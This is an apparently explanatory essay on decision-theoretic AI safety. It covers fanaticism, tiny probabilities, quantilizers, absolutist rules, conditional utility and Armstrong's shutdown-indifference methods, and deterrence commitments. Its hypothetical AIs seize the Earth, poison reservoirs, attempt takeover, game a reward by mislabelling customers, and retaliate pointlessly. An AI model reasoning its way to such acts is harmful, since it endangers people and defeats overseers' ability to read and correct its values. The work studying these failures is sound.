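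Changing the goal can remove the reason to recount. Gallow's AI, whose goal is to deliver milk as soon as possible, has no time to take over the world first, but it might do so afterwards to make sure the milk had arrived. An AI that must deliver the milk within ten minutes has nothing left to achieve once the time is up. An AI with a target of a million paperclips every year has a different reason not to seize the Earth to check this year's total. People might resist and stop next year's production, which is probably a much larger risk than a miscount after thousands of checks.

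### What it costs to refuse long shots

Giving the AI a decision rule that refuses long shots is an obvious response, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any such rule has an unwelcome consequence of its own. They imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the man's ticket gives 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below one in 10²¹, and he dies that night.

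Any theory that ranks such prospects must have at least one of these properties:

- Recklessness: for any sure payoff, however good, and any positive probability, however small, a large enough finite payoff at that probability is better.
- Timidity: in some cases no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

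The argument for this starts with a sure payoff. If the theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slightly lower probability. Repeating this exchange a finite number of times can lower the probability to one in a trillion, or to any other positive probability. If each prospect is better than the one before and the theory is transitive, the last is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

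Recklessness is nearly the same as what other philosophers call fanaticism. An agent that maximizes expected utility is reckless about a good if its utility from that good has no upper limit, and timid if it has one. Non-transitive preferences avoid both, but an agent with such preferences can lose money through repeated trades.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity is harder to accept than it looks. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. In the cases where it would save them, a second raffle saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. The second raffle seems clearly better. After a thousand such changes, each multiplying the larger number of lives by ten and subtracting one from the smaller, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every step is an improvement, the last raffle must be better than the first,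 but a timid theory can imply that it isn't.

Recklessness also has problems. One comes from the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. A reckless agent therefore prefers the gamble to every prize the gamble could actually give. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, under weak assumptions, reckless agents prefer any chance of an infinite prize to the certainty of any finite one. An AI that valued happy years without limit, and couldn't completely rule out an infinite number of them, would sacrifice everyone alive for the smallest increase in that chance.

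Some philosophers accept fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that people who reject it may prefer a safe option to a risky one while knowing that they would prefer the risky one whatever they learned about how well life went in an ancient civilization. Nothing they do now affects that civilization, so it seems strange that learning about it should change their choice.

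The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell replies in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that the general principle behind this argument is inconsistent with fanaticism itself. Two separate St Petersburg gambles are equally good before either is played. But once one has paid out, a fanatic would prefer the other gamble to the prize, whatever finite amount it turned out to be. So fanatics, too, can know in advance that they would change their minds whatever they learned. Wilkinson's supporters could limit the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes, where this conflict doesn't arise, but they would need a reason for the limit.

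Tarsney proposes a rule that makes long shots optional by forbidding only *stochastically dominated* options. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of payoff and more likely to reach some. The reservoir gamble doesn't dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing is certain to avoid a loss, so the rule permits doing nothing.

The rule looks too weak, since it also seems to let an agent refuse a coin toss that loses 1 unit or wins 2. Tarsney answers that an agent who cares about the total value in the world is usually very uncertain how much there is apart from what her own choice adds or removes. Adding the same uncertain background value to both options can make the one with the higher expected value dominate. For example, the background value might follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and thins out exponentially on both sides, more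 slowly when its scale s is larger. If s is 10 units, the coin toss dominates refusing it. The reservoir gamble dominates doing nothing only if s is above about 10¹⁴ units, the sure loss divided by the probability of the prize.

This seems a good defence of people who decline Pascal's Mugging, but it is less reassuring about an AI, because the rule permits the AI either to poison the reservoir or to leave it alone. An AI that cared about everything in the universe might be so uncertain about the total that s exceeded 10¹⁴, and the rule would then require it to take the gamble.

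### Ignoring tiny probabilities

An engineer could instead make an AI treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this rule in 1714. With a threshold of one in a hundred million, the AI would refuse the reservoir gamble and stop counting its paperclips.

The main difficulty is deciding where to put the threshold. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an online essay, points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks. An AI that ignored such risks could cause a catastrophe it was trying to avoid, like the harm-averse AI that rounded a one-in-a-million risk down to zero. With a lower threshold, the AI would take more long shots into account. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests there may be a principled reason for ignoring some probabilities, but says the exact cut-off remains somewhat arbitrary.

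The rule also depends on how finely the AI divides outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a 50% chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so an AI that listed them separately would ignore them all. An AI that listed a massacre as many separate possibilities could ignore it for the same reason.

They describe a better version, *tail discounting*, which ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends, except to break ties. The choice then depends much less on how finely the AI describes the outcomes. But if the threshold is 0.00001, the AI will still give up any sure gain for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one. It will also prefer saving one life with a probability just above the threshold to saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it.

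### Putting a limit on utility

A bound on utility sets a minimum probability for each sacrifice. If no prize can be worth more than M, an AI will accept a sure loss of k only when its chance of the prize is above k/M. With a bound of a million units, the AI would poison the reservoir, a loss of 100 units, only if its chance of the prize were above one in 10,000. A mugger who promised more than a million units would not make the AI any more willing.

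The protection depends on k, the AI's concern for the people it would harm, and a limit on value can reduce this concern. Beckstead and Thomas note that when value has an upper limit, the value of what anyone does here can depend on what exists in distant galaxies. Suppose an AI values happy lives up to a limit and believes the rest of the universe already contains almost enough of them to reach it. Losing everyone on Earth would then barely lower its utility. A lower limit causes a similar problem, because an AI that thinks the world is already almost as bad as possible will judge that further deaths make it barely worse.

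Bounded utility can also encourage bets on unlikely possibilities. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, the historians of a utopia are nearly certain that the past was as good as the present, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. If the past was good, the world's utility is already so close to its upper limit that a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. A benefit that goes to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real, could therefore have higher expected utility than the modest benefit to everyone.

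Designers who were unsure whether value has a limit might want the AI to share their uncertainty. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if the AI handled that uncertainty by maximizing expected utility, even a slight belief in a reckless theory of value would make it reckless. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) describe a milder case in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*. A firefighting robot can enter only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains one collapsed person, and there is a 50% chance that the left-hand room contains four people. The robot has 99% confidence in a theory that counts expected lives saved and 1% in a theory of strict duties.

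| | Lives-saved theory (99%) | Duty theory (1%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right-hand room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot follows the theory it thinks is almost certainly wrong and enters the right-hand room, because that theory uses larger numbers. Szabo and colleagues prove that averaging always has this weakness. They propose using the median score instead, weighted by confidence, which would send the robot to the left, and they show that this rule isn't fanatical. The same approach would be dangerous for ordinary risks, though, because an AI that compared only the median outcomes of its actions would ignore a 49% chance of killing everyone.

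### Satisficers and quantilizers

A satisficer stops looking once it finds an option that is good enough. If an AI needs only a 95% chance of having made a million paperclips, it has no reason to recount them once it is that sure. But taking the Earth apart would also be good enough, so the AI could settle on that, as the agent in the paperclip factory settled on plan C. It could also build a maximizer to do the job, unless its designers found a way to rule this out.

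The choice of threshold also matters. If the AI accepts any action with an expected utility of at least 500, it accepts the reservoir gamble, which has 900, and rejects leaving the reservoir alone, which has 0. The AI then does the harm because it is satisficing. It would not do the harm if the threshold applied to the probability of success instead.

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* in 2016. It starts with a base distribution of actions that designers consider fairly safe, such as the actions a person might take in the same position. It ranks these by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so if harmful actions have a base rate of h, then

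P(harm) ≤ h / q

Suppose people in the AI's position would poison a reservoir once in a billion cases, and the AI picks at random from the best thousandth of the actions those people would take. Its chance of poisoning the reservoir is at most one in a million, however large the prize is. Raising the prize from 10¹⁵ to 3^^^^3 could move the poisoning to the top of the ranking, but couldn't raise its chance above that limit.

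The bound depends on the base rate of harm, and even a low rate adds up over many choices. An AI that made a million separate choices, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, would cause one such harm on average. People also rarely have the opportunity to do what a very powerful AI could, so their past behaviour is weak evidence of how often they would do it. Reducing q makes the AI more effective but weakens the guarantee, and as q approaches zero the quantilizer becomes a maximizer over the actions in its base distribution.

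### Absolute prohibitions

A prohibition can stop the AI from poisoning the reservoir, however valuable the possible outcome. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training AIs to refuse certain acts regardless of how much value they might produce. The AI he describes first compares how seriously each act would violate its duties, and considers other kinds of value only to break ties. He argues that if an AI wants to kill millions of people, it is much more likely that its goals are wrong than that people would want it to go ahead.

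The prohibition doesn't require false beliefs. Barrington considers an AI that could replace humanity with a larger number of happier beings. An absolutist AI could correctly forecast that the replacement would produce more value and still refuse. Designers might instead try to stop the AI by making it believe that humans are more valuable than any number of these beings, but a capable AI could find evidence against that belief or draw further false conclusions from it.

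Almost every action carries some risk of killing someone, so an AI banned from taking any such risk could do almost nothing. Barrington proposes rounding the expected violation instead of the probability. Suppose each death counts as −1 and the AI rounds to the nearest hundredth. A 0.1% risk of killing one person gives −0.001, which rounds to zero, so the AI may take the risk for a good enough reason. A 0.1% risk of killing a billion people gives −1,000,000, so the prohibition applies. An AI that rounded all probabilities below 1% to zero would ignore both risks.

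An AI could still divide a forbidden risk into many small ones, each of which rounds to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the AI takes more risk. He also warns of loopholes, since an AI that must not kill might make people so miserable that they kill themselves.

His rule violates the *sure thing principle*, a standard condition on rational choice. Under this principle, if an agent should do something when an event occurs and also when it doesn't, then it should do it even without knowing which is the case. In his example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He points a revolver with 100 chambers at Amber, and exactly one chamber is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, firing will kill her but save many other people. Otherwise, firing will only frighten her. Ronnie shouldn't fire if he knows that the first chamber is loaded, because he would be killing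 her, or if he knows that it's empty, because he would frighten her for nothing. But if he doesn't know, and rounds a 1% risk of killing her to zero, the lives he might save make firing the better choice.

Barrington argues that such violations wouldn't make an AI behave irrationally or pressure it to become a maximizer. Even if he is wrong, an AI that sometimes made Ronnie's choice would probably worry its neighbours less than one that poisoned reservoirs. The more serious problem seems to be listing every act the prohibition should cover.

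### Risk aversion

Risk-averse agents prefer a sure payoff to a gamble with the same expected payoff. In expected utility theory, this means that each additional unit of a good adds less utility than the last. As Beckstead and Thomas explain, risk aversion rules out recklessness only if utility also has an upper limit. Suppose an AI's utility is the square root of the number of paperclips. This AI is risk-averse but still reckless, because it will give up 100 paperclips for a one-in-a-trillion chance of more than 10²⁶. An AI indifferent to risk would do so for the same chance of more than 10¹⁴.

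Stronger risk aversion could make an AI easier to bargain with. Suppose its utility is x/(x + 1), where x is the resources it controls and one unit is an amount people can safely offer it. Accepting one unit gives it a utility of 0.5. Its utility is always below 1, so a 10% chance of taking over the world, with nothing if it fails, has an expected utility below 0.1 however much the world contains. The AI therefore accepts the offer. If people offer it nothing, or it doesn't believe them, it expects a utility of 0 from not attempting a takeover, so it attempts one.

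In another theory, by the philosopher Lara Buchak, a risk-averse agent gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of each option. For a single prize with probability p, the agent multiplies the prize's utility by r(p) instead of p. If r(p) is p², a one-in-a-trillion chance has a weight of 10⁻²⁴, so the AI wouldn't poison the reservoir for a prize of 10¹⁵, but it would for one above 10²⁶.

This kind of risk aversion also makes the paperclip counter more dangerous, because the AI wants so badly to avoid the small chance that it has miscounted. The gain from reducing that chance from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰ becomes

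(1 − 10⁻¹⁰)² − (1 − 10⁻⁹)² ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁹

which is twice what it was before. An AI that gave human survival a weight of one in a billion would have left the Earth alone if it maximized expected utility. With the same weight and the same forecasts, the risk-averse AI takes it apart.

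## Can values make an AI act on a possibility it does not believe in?

An AI can behave as if an event were certain, while giving it almost no chance of happening, if its utility function counts outcomes only when the event occurs. An AI with such a function has *conditional utility*. It can behave this way without a false belief or the enormous prize on which fanaticism depends.

### A flood wall for a dam that will hold

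Suppose an AI's utility function counts only outcomes in which a dam bursts this year, and the AI correctly gives that event, E, one chance in a million. It can demolish a row of homes and build a flood wall in their place (act a), which is worth 10 if the dam bursts. Or it can pile sandbags in front of the homes (act b), which is worth 3 if the dam bursts. If the dam holds, both acts are worth 0. Then

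EU(a) = 0.000001 × 10 = 0.00001

EU(b) = 0.000001 × 3 = 0.000003

The AI demolishes the homes even though it is 99.9999% sure that its choice will make no difference to anything it values. An AI that was certain the dam would burst would compare 10 with 3 and also demolish them.

Demolishing the homes raises expected utility by seven millionths, so the harm is not strictly pointless. In the reservoir example, the AI needed a prize of 10¹⁵ to outweigh deaths that it counted as a loss of 100. Here a prize of 10 is enough, because the AI counts the loss of the homes as zero if the dam holds. Even if engineers showed that the dam was a thousand times safer than the AI had thought, the gain would fall to seven billionths and the AI would still demolish the homes.

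A very small concern for what happens if the dam holds would change its mind. Let c be the utility the AI loses by demolishing the homes in that case. The gain from the harm is then

G = 0.000001 × 7 − 0.999999 × c

which is negative if c is more than about seven millionths. An AI that gave the homes a weight of one hundred-thousandth would choose the sandbags. An AI that was certain the dam would burst would ignore c, however large it was, because it would never expect to pay it.

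Now suppose an AI controls a country's weapons and values only outcomes in which a neighbouring country is about to attack. If an attack is coming, striking first is worth 10 and waiting is worth 3. With the same one-in-a-million chance of an attack, the AI strikes first, although it is almost sure that the neighbour is peaceful. If it sees no troops across the border, it lowers its estimate of the danger. But it still cares only about the possibilities in which an attack is coming, and in those the neighbour must have hidden its troops, so it plans its strike against a hidden army.

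An engineer could create a utility function like this by accident, for example by scoring an emergency planner only on how well it does in emergencies. Some AI safety researchers have also proposed giving AIs conditional utility on purpose, to make them safer.

### Disbelief by design

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes several ways to adjust an AI's rewards so that it becomes indifferent to something, such as whether people switch it off. One aim is "effective disbelief", which means making an AI act as if some event could never happen. In his online post *Utility vs Probability*, Stuart Armstrong warns that giving the AI a false belief instead is dangerous, partly because the belief might not last.

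The alternative is to give the AI a reward that doesn't depend on its actions if the event happens. Someone who is convinced that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent whose reward is fixed whenever the coin lands heads will do the same, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward.

Let Z be an event that the agent can't influence. The agent receives a constant c if Z happens and its ordinary reward R if it doesn't. Its expected reward is

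P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × E(R | not Z)

where E(R | not Z) is the average of R over the cases in which Z doesn't happen. Nothing the agent does changes P(Z), c or P(not Z), so the best plan is the one that maximizes E(R | not Z). An agent that thought Z impossible would choose the same plan. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true probabilities.

They illustrate this with a robot at a concert. The robot gives out wristbands marked "18 and over" and later earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. It loses 1 if it asks a customer for ID, or if a human finds it made a mistake with a wristband, but humans check only 1% of customers. Half the customers are old enough to drink, and the robot can judge this correctly from their looks two thirds of the time. Its best plan is to give everyone a wristband, which earns 0.99 per customer on average. Giving them only to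 people who look old enough would earn about 0.50.

The designers can correct this by making the robot's rewards count only when a human checks the customer. The robot then acts as if humans check everyone, and gives wristbands only to people it believes are old enough. It still knows that 99% of its mistakes would go unnoticed, but its rewards make it act on the unlikely case, just as the other AI's values lead it to tear down homes.

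Armstrong's most extreme version involves what he calls "false thermodynamic miracles". Someone sends an "ON" signal, and an AI values only worlds in which a freak random event overwrites the signal. Until the signal arrives, the AI plans as if it will never get through. If "ON" does arrive, the AI knows that almost certainly nothing overwrote the signal. It still acts as if a freak event had replaced the signal with an identical one, because those are the only remaining worlds it values.

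### If the AI can cause the event

Effective disbelief works only for events that the AI can't make more or less likely. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such events "unriggable". If the flood-wall AI could build its wall and then blow up the dam, it would raise its expected utility from a hundred-thousandth to 10. The AI that values only worlds in which an attack is coming would have a similar reason to provoke one.

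How the AI would use such power depends on the constant it receives when the event doesn't happen. While the AI has no influence over the dam, that constant doesn't affect its choice between the wall and the sandbags. Once it has influence, a constant of 0 gives it a reason to destroy the dam, 50 gives it a reason to protect the dam, and 10 would make it indifferent.

*Utility vs Probability* describes two difficulties with choosing a constant that makes the AI indifferent. Designers would need the AI's own probabilities to calculate the constant, and later events could end the indifference. For example, an AI might be indifferent to how a coin lands until someone it dislikes bets on heads, after which it would prefer tails. The designers would have to correct for every such event that could happen before the coin landed.

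Another solution is to replace the event with one the AI can't influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest rewarding the concert robot according to whether a customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked ID. Giving wristbands to teenagers doesn't change whether they would have had one in that case.

### The same choices from different beliefs

Conditional utility is an extreme case of *state-dependent utility*, in which the value of a result depends on what else is true. If s is a possible state of the world, expected utility becomes

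EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Probability and utility affect the agent's choices only through their product. If an observer doubles the probability of one state, halves every utility in that state and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, the agent's predicted choices stay the same.

The table describes two AIs that are each deciding whether to strike a neighbour first. Gains and losses are relative to waiting.

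| | Chance it gives to an attack | Gain from striking if an attack is coming | Loss from striking if none is coming | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken AI | 90% | 10 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Callous AI | 10% | 90 | 5 | 4.5 |

If the true chance of an attack is 10%, the mistaken AI overestimates the danger but cares a lot about avoiding harm to a peaceful neighbour. The callous AI forecasts correctly but cares much less. Both strike, and someone who saw only the strike couldn't tell which AI was responsible. Preventing another strike would require better information for the mistaken AI but different values for the callous one.

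The online essay *utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives a less violent example. Two billionaires, April and Autumn, think that funding research on AI alignment has a 0.001% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. That makes the research worth 100,000 lives on average, so they give their money to a malaria charity that does more good. Later, both come to value the research at a billion lives and fund it instead. April has changed her beliefs, for example by raising the chance of success to 10%, while Autumn has changed her values, for example by deciding that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives.

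Economists know this as a gap in Leonard Savage's 1954 theory. Savage showed how to work out an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences among actions, if those preferences meet certain conditions. He assumed that the value of a prize doesn't depend on the state in which the agent receives it. Karni and Schmeidler find in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* that without this assumption, the probabilities are no longer unique.

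Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, explains the problem with a well-known case. Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and he thinks the two equally likely. A decision theorist offers him bets to discover his opinion. If Mr Smith would enjoy money half as much after his wife's death, the theorist would infer from his bets that he gives her a two-thirds chance of survival. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he would stake any sum on her survival, and the theorist, using Savage's method, would infer that he was certain of it. In both cases his preferences meet all of Savage's conditions, so the theorist could not detect the mistake from his choices.

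Baccelli calls an event "cognitively null" if the agent gives it no chance and "conatively null" if the agent doesn't care what it receives in that event. For the flood-wall AI, the event that the dam holds is conatively null. An observer who used Savage's method would conclude that the AI was sure the dam would burst.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

The two AIs in the table both maximize expected utility. An observer who doesn't know how an agent makes decisions has a harder task. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a "planner", which turns that reward function into behaviour and includes the agent's biases and reasoning errors. The paper is about machines that learn what humans want by watching them, but the mathematics also applies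 to people watching a machine.

They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour regardless. An AI that strikes its neighbours might therefore have any of these combinations:

- A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward for doing exactly what it does.
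- A planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a penalty for doing exactly what it does.
- A planner that ignores rewards, and a reward function that is zero everywhere.

All three predict the same action in every situation, so watching the AI for longer wouldn't help an observer choose between them. Preferring the simplest explanation may not rule out the strange ones either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and find that the strange explanations are very simple by this measure.

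Any correct explanation, including the true one, contains enough information to reproduce the AI's behaviour. A few more lines of code can turn that behaviour into any of the three combinations above, so none of the three can be much longer than the simplest correct explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish an AI that skilfully pursues violence from one that wants peace and systematically does the opposite of what would achieve it. Including a program's running time in the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem.

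These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language that described the right explanation with a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but they don't give a precise general definition of a reasonable one. They also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is far from the simplest, because it would have to record the size of every bias and details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument may be weaker for an AI with a simple planner, but simplicity would still not distinguish its goals from their opposites.

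They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as rational or what an agent is likely to want, and that these can't be learned from observation alone. People make such assumptions all the time, for example that someone who lost a game of chess was trying to win. Assuming that an AI maximizes expected utility rules out planners that ignore rewards or seek the lowest ones. But an observer who assumes this still can't tell whether the AI is the mistaken one or the callous one.

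### Telling values from beliefs

Engineers could first test the AI by giving it more information. If they gave the mistaken AI everything the callous AI knows, and it learned normally, its estimate of the danger would fall from 90% to 10%. Its expected gain from striking would become 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 45 = −39.5, so it would stop. The callous AI would learn nothing new and would still strike. The test would fail if the mistaken AI kept its belief regardless of the evidence.

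Armstrong gives a similar contrast using a fair coin. An AI that starts with a 2/3 probability of heads will move its estimate toward 1/2 as it studies the coin, but an AI that gets double the reward when the coin lands heads will go on acting as if the probability were 2/3, however much it learns.

Bets are less reliable, because they reveal an agent's beliefs only if it values the stakes equally whatever happens. Baccelli describes an expert who believes a politician will win an election but regards his victory as such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any money she had afterwards. She would bet as if she expected him to lose. Similarly, the flood-wall AI would bet everything on the dam bursting.

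People can ask the AI for a forecast instead of offering it bets, but rewarding an accurate answer can bring back the same problem. If the flood-wall AI values the reward only when the dam bursts, its best answer is that the dam is certain to burst, even if it thinks a burst is unlikely. A forecast is better evidence of what the AI believes if the AI produces it independently of its utility function, but people still need some reason to trust what it reports.

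Engineers could instead state the probabilities themselves and ask the AI to make imaginary choices. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) combines an agent's ordinary preferences with its preferences among lotteries whose prizes specify both a state of the world and what the agent receives in it. The mistaken AI would strike only if the stated chance of an attack were above about 82%, while the callous AI would strike at anything above about 5%. Since the engineers supply the probabilities, the difference must come from the AIs' values. The engineers can then learn about the AIs' beliefs from their ordinary choices.

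The flood-wall AI would build the wall given any stated chance above zero that the dam will burst. This would show that it doesn't care what happens if the dam holds, but not how likely it thinks a burst is. Baccelli argues that any complete solution to the problem needs preferences that go beyond choices. An agent can't normally choose which state of the world it is in, so the engineers would have to rely on its answers to hypothetical questions.

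They could also look inside the AI. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and calls his bet. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win. Alice could be running a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Or she could be running one that estimates it from Bob's confident behaviour and calls if it is *below* 50%. Both programs call, but the code shows that Alice is trying to win in the first case and lose in the second.

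This works only if the engineers know what each part of the program represents. A variable called "chance of winning" might measure something else, and a trained neural network doesn't come with labelled variables. To tell whether an AI struck because it expected an attack or because it ignored every scenario without one, engineers would have to find its forecast inside the network and check that the forecast affected its choice.

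## Could an AI carry out a harm that no longer serves any purpose because its policy requires it?

An AI that settles in advance on a policy, meaning a complete plan for what to do in every situation, can later do harm that it knows will gain it nothing. An AI that chooses acts one at a time picks the available act with the highest expected utility from then on. An AI that chooses a policy compares whole plans and follows the best one, even in a situation where a different act would now serve it better. The two methods usually lead to the same behaviour, but they can differ when others can foresee what the AI will do and respond in advance.

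### A threat that fails

Suppose a rival might attack an AI's factory, and the AI would lose 100 units of value if it did. The AI could retaliate by wrecking the rival's city, but the AI would lose another 5 units and repair nothing. The rival has a 50% chance of attacking if it expects no retaliation, and a 1% chance if it can see that the AI is bound to retaliate.

| Policy | Chance of attack | Loss if attacked | Expected loss |
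|---|---|---|---|
| Never retaliate | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Always retaliate | 1% | 105 | 1.05 |

An AI that chooses between these policies will choose to retaliate. In 99 cases out of 100 the rival stays away and nobody gets hurt. In the remaining case the factory is already in ruins, and the AI wrecks the city although it knows this will only add to its losses. The gain from the harm at that moment is

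G = −105 − (−100) = −5

As shown earlier, an AI that maximizes the expected utility of each act won't do harm when G is negative. It would leave the city alone, but a rival who foresaw this would attack half the time.

Both AIs have the same utility function and the same forecasts, including how often rivals attack each kind of AI, but they have different decision rules. Better information wouldn't stop the AI that follows the policy from retaliating, because it already knows that retaliating is useless.

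Concern for the victims might not stop it either. If L is the cost of an attack, r the cost of retaliating, and p₀ and p₁ the chances of attack without and with the policy, then retaliating is the better policy when

p₁ × (L + r) < p₀ × L

With the numbers above, this holds whenever r is below 4,900. If the AI counts the harm to the city as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from the policy of retaliation is 0.01 × 1,105 = 11.05, well below 50. The AI would wreck the city after an attack even though it considers this ten times as bad as the attack itself.

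### Binding oneself in advance

The economist Thomas Schelling made commitment a central topic in the study of conflict with his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) credits him and other theorists with noticing that being irrational, having fewer options or knowing less may help someone deter an attack. For example, a small country might keep a larger one out if it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal.

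An AI that chooses single acts can also commit itself to retaliation. Before any attack, it could build a machine that retaliates automatically and that nobody can switch off. Building the machine is a single act that reduces the expected loss from 50 to 1.05, so the AI builds it. If the rival attacks anyway, the machine wrecks the city, even though the AI would stop the machine if it could.

The AI could also change what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) quotes a suggestion by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that an AI might add a term to its utility function that favours revenge even when revenge would leave it worse off. This would deter opponents only if the AI could convince them that the term was there. Miller and colleagues doubt that reputation would always be an adequate substitute.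 An AI that broke its word could rewrite itself to become trustworthy again, so it would have less to lose by breaking it.

If an AI learns to value revenge, its utility function has changed and it no longer considers retaliation pointless. The harder case is an AI whose utility function hasn't changed and which could leave a city alone, but wrecks it because doing so was part of the best policy. Philosophers disagree about whether this could be rational.

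### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a rival's nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It can't bluff, because spies or leaks would probably expose the bluff. If the rival attacked anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. Kavka argues that the nation would be right to form the intention to retaliate, but wrong to carry it out.

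This conflicts with the common belief that it is wrong to intend an act one knows to be wrong. Kavka explains that people normally judge an intention by the act it leads to, because that act is usually its only important effect. But a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, the act never happens. Someone can want to have such an intention without wanting to carry it out.

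However, a good and rational leader can't sincerely intend to retaliate, because she knows that after an attack she would have conclusive reasons not to. Kavka concludes that to form this intention she might have to corrupt herself, perhaps through re-education that made her care more about punishing the guilty than about protecting the innocent.

Kavka's later "toxin puzzle" removes the threat and the moral question. In the version given in Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994), a rich scholar will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting damage. The scholar is very good at detecting insincerity, and nothing you do in the morning affects the payment. By then you have no reason to drink, since you either have the money already or won't get it. But if you know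 at midnight that you will have no reason to drink, you can't sincerely intend to, and you don't get the million. Kavka thought drinking the toxin could not be rational.

### Gauthier's defence and its limits

The philosopher David Gauthier at first defended carrying out threats. According to the summary in *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991), he argued that if forming an intention maximizes expected utility, the intention is rational, and that this makes the intended act rational too, even if the act itself doesn't maximize expected utility. On this view, the AI would be rational to wreck the city.

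*Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), by the philosopher David Lewis, argues that it can be right to form the intention to retaliate and still wrong to retaliate, because forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts. Lewis also considers the objection that you can form a real intention only by giving yourself a desire that will move you to fulfil it, and that retaliating would then be rational because it satisfies that desire. He answers that if the new desire conflicts with everything else you want, retaliating is rational only in a minimal sense.

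Gauthier later withdrew part of his defence. He still holds that you should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. But he now thinks it is rational to keep a commitment only if keeping it leaves you better off than you would have expected to be if you hadn't made it. Carrying out a single failed threat doesn't pass this test. In his example, two farmers maintain a shared lane, and one threatens to stop if the other does. If the other stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the first farmer with a ruined lane, which is worse for him than maintaining it alone. He has also learned from the failure that making the threat was a mistake.

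A general policy of threats can pass the test even when a single threat doesn't. Suppose the AI faces 200 rivals like the one above, each of whom can attack once. A policy of retaliation reduces the number of attacks it expects from 100 to two, and its expected loss from 10,000 to 210. If one rival attacks, wrecking that rival's city adds 5 to the AI's losses, but the AI can still be far better off than it would have been without the policy. Gauthier's revised view therefore allows it to retaliate.

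His view still forbids what he calls an "apocalyptic threat", where the agent would lose more by carrying out the threat than it gained from the whole policy. If wrecking a city would start a war in which the AI lost 20,000, the AI could not rationally do it, and so could not sincerely threaten it. But this limit depends only on the AI's own losses. An AI that gives people no weight might lose little by destroying a city, however terrible that was for the people living there.

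### Functional and updateless decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a rule that lets an agent follow the best policy without committing to it beforehand. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act that will cause the best results. A functional decision theorist instead treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best, taking into account everyone who has correctly predicted it.

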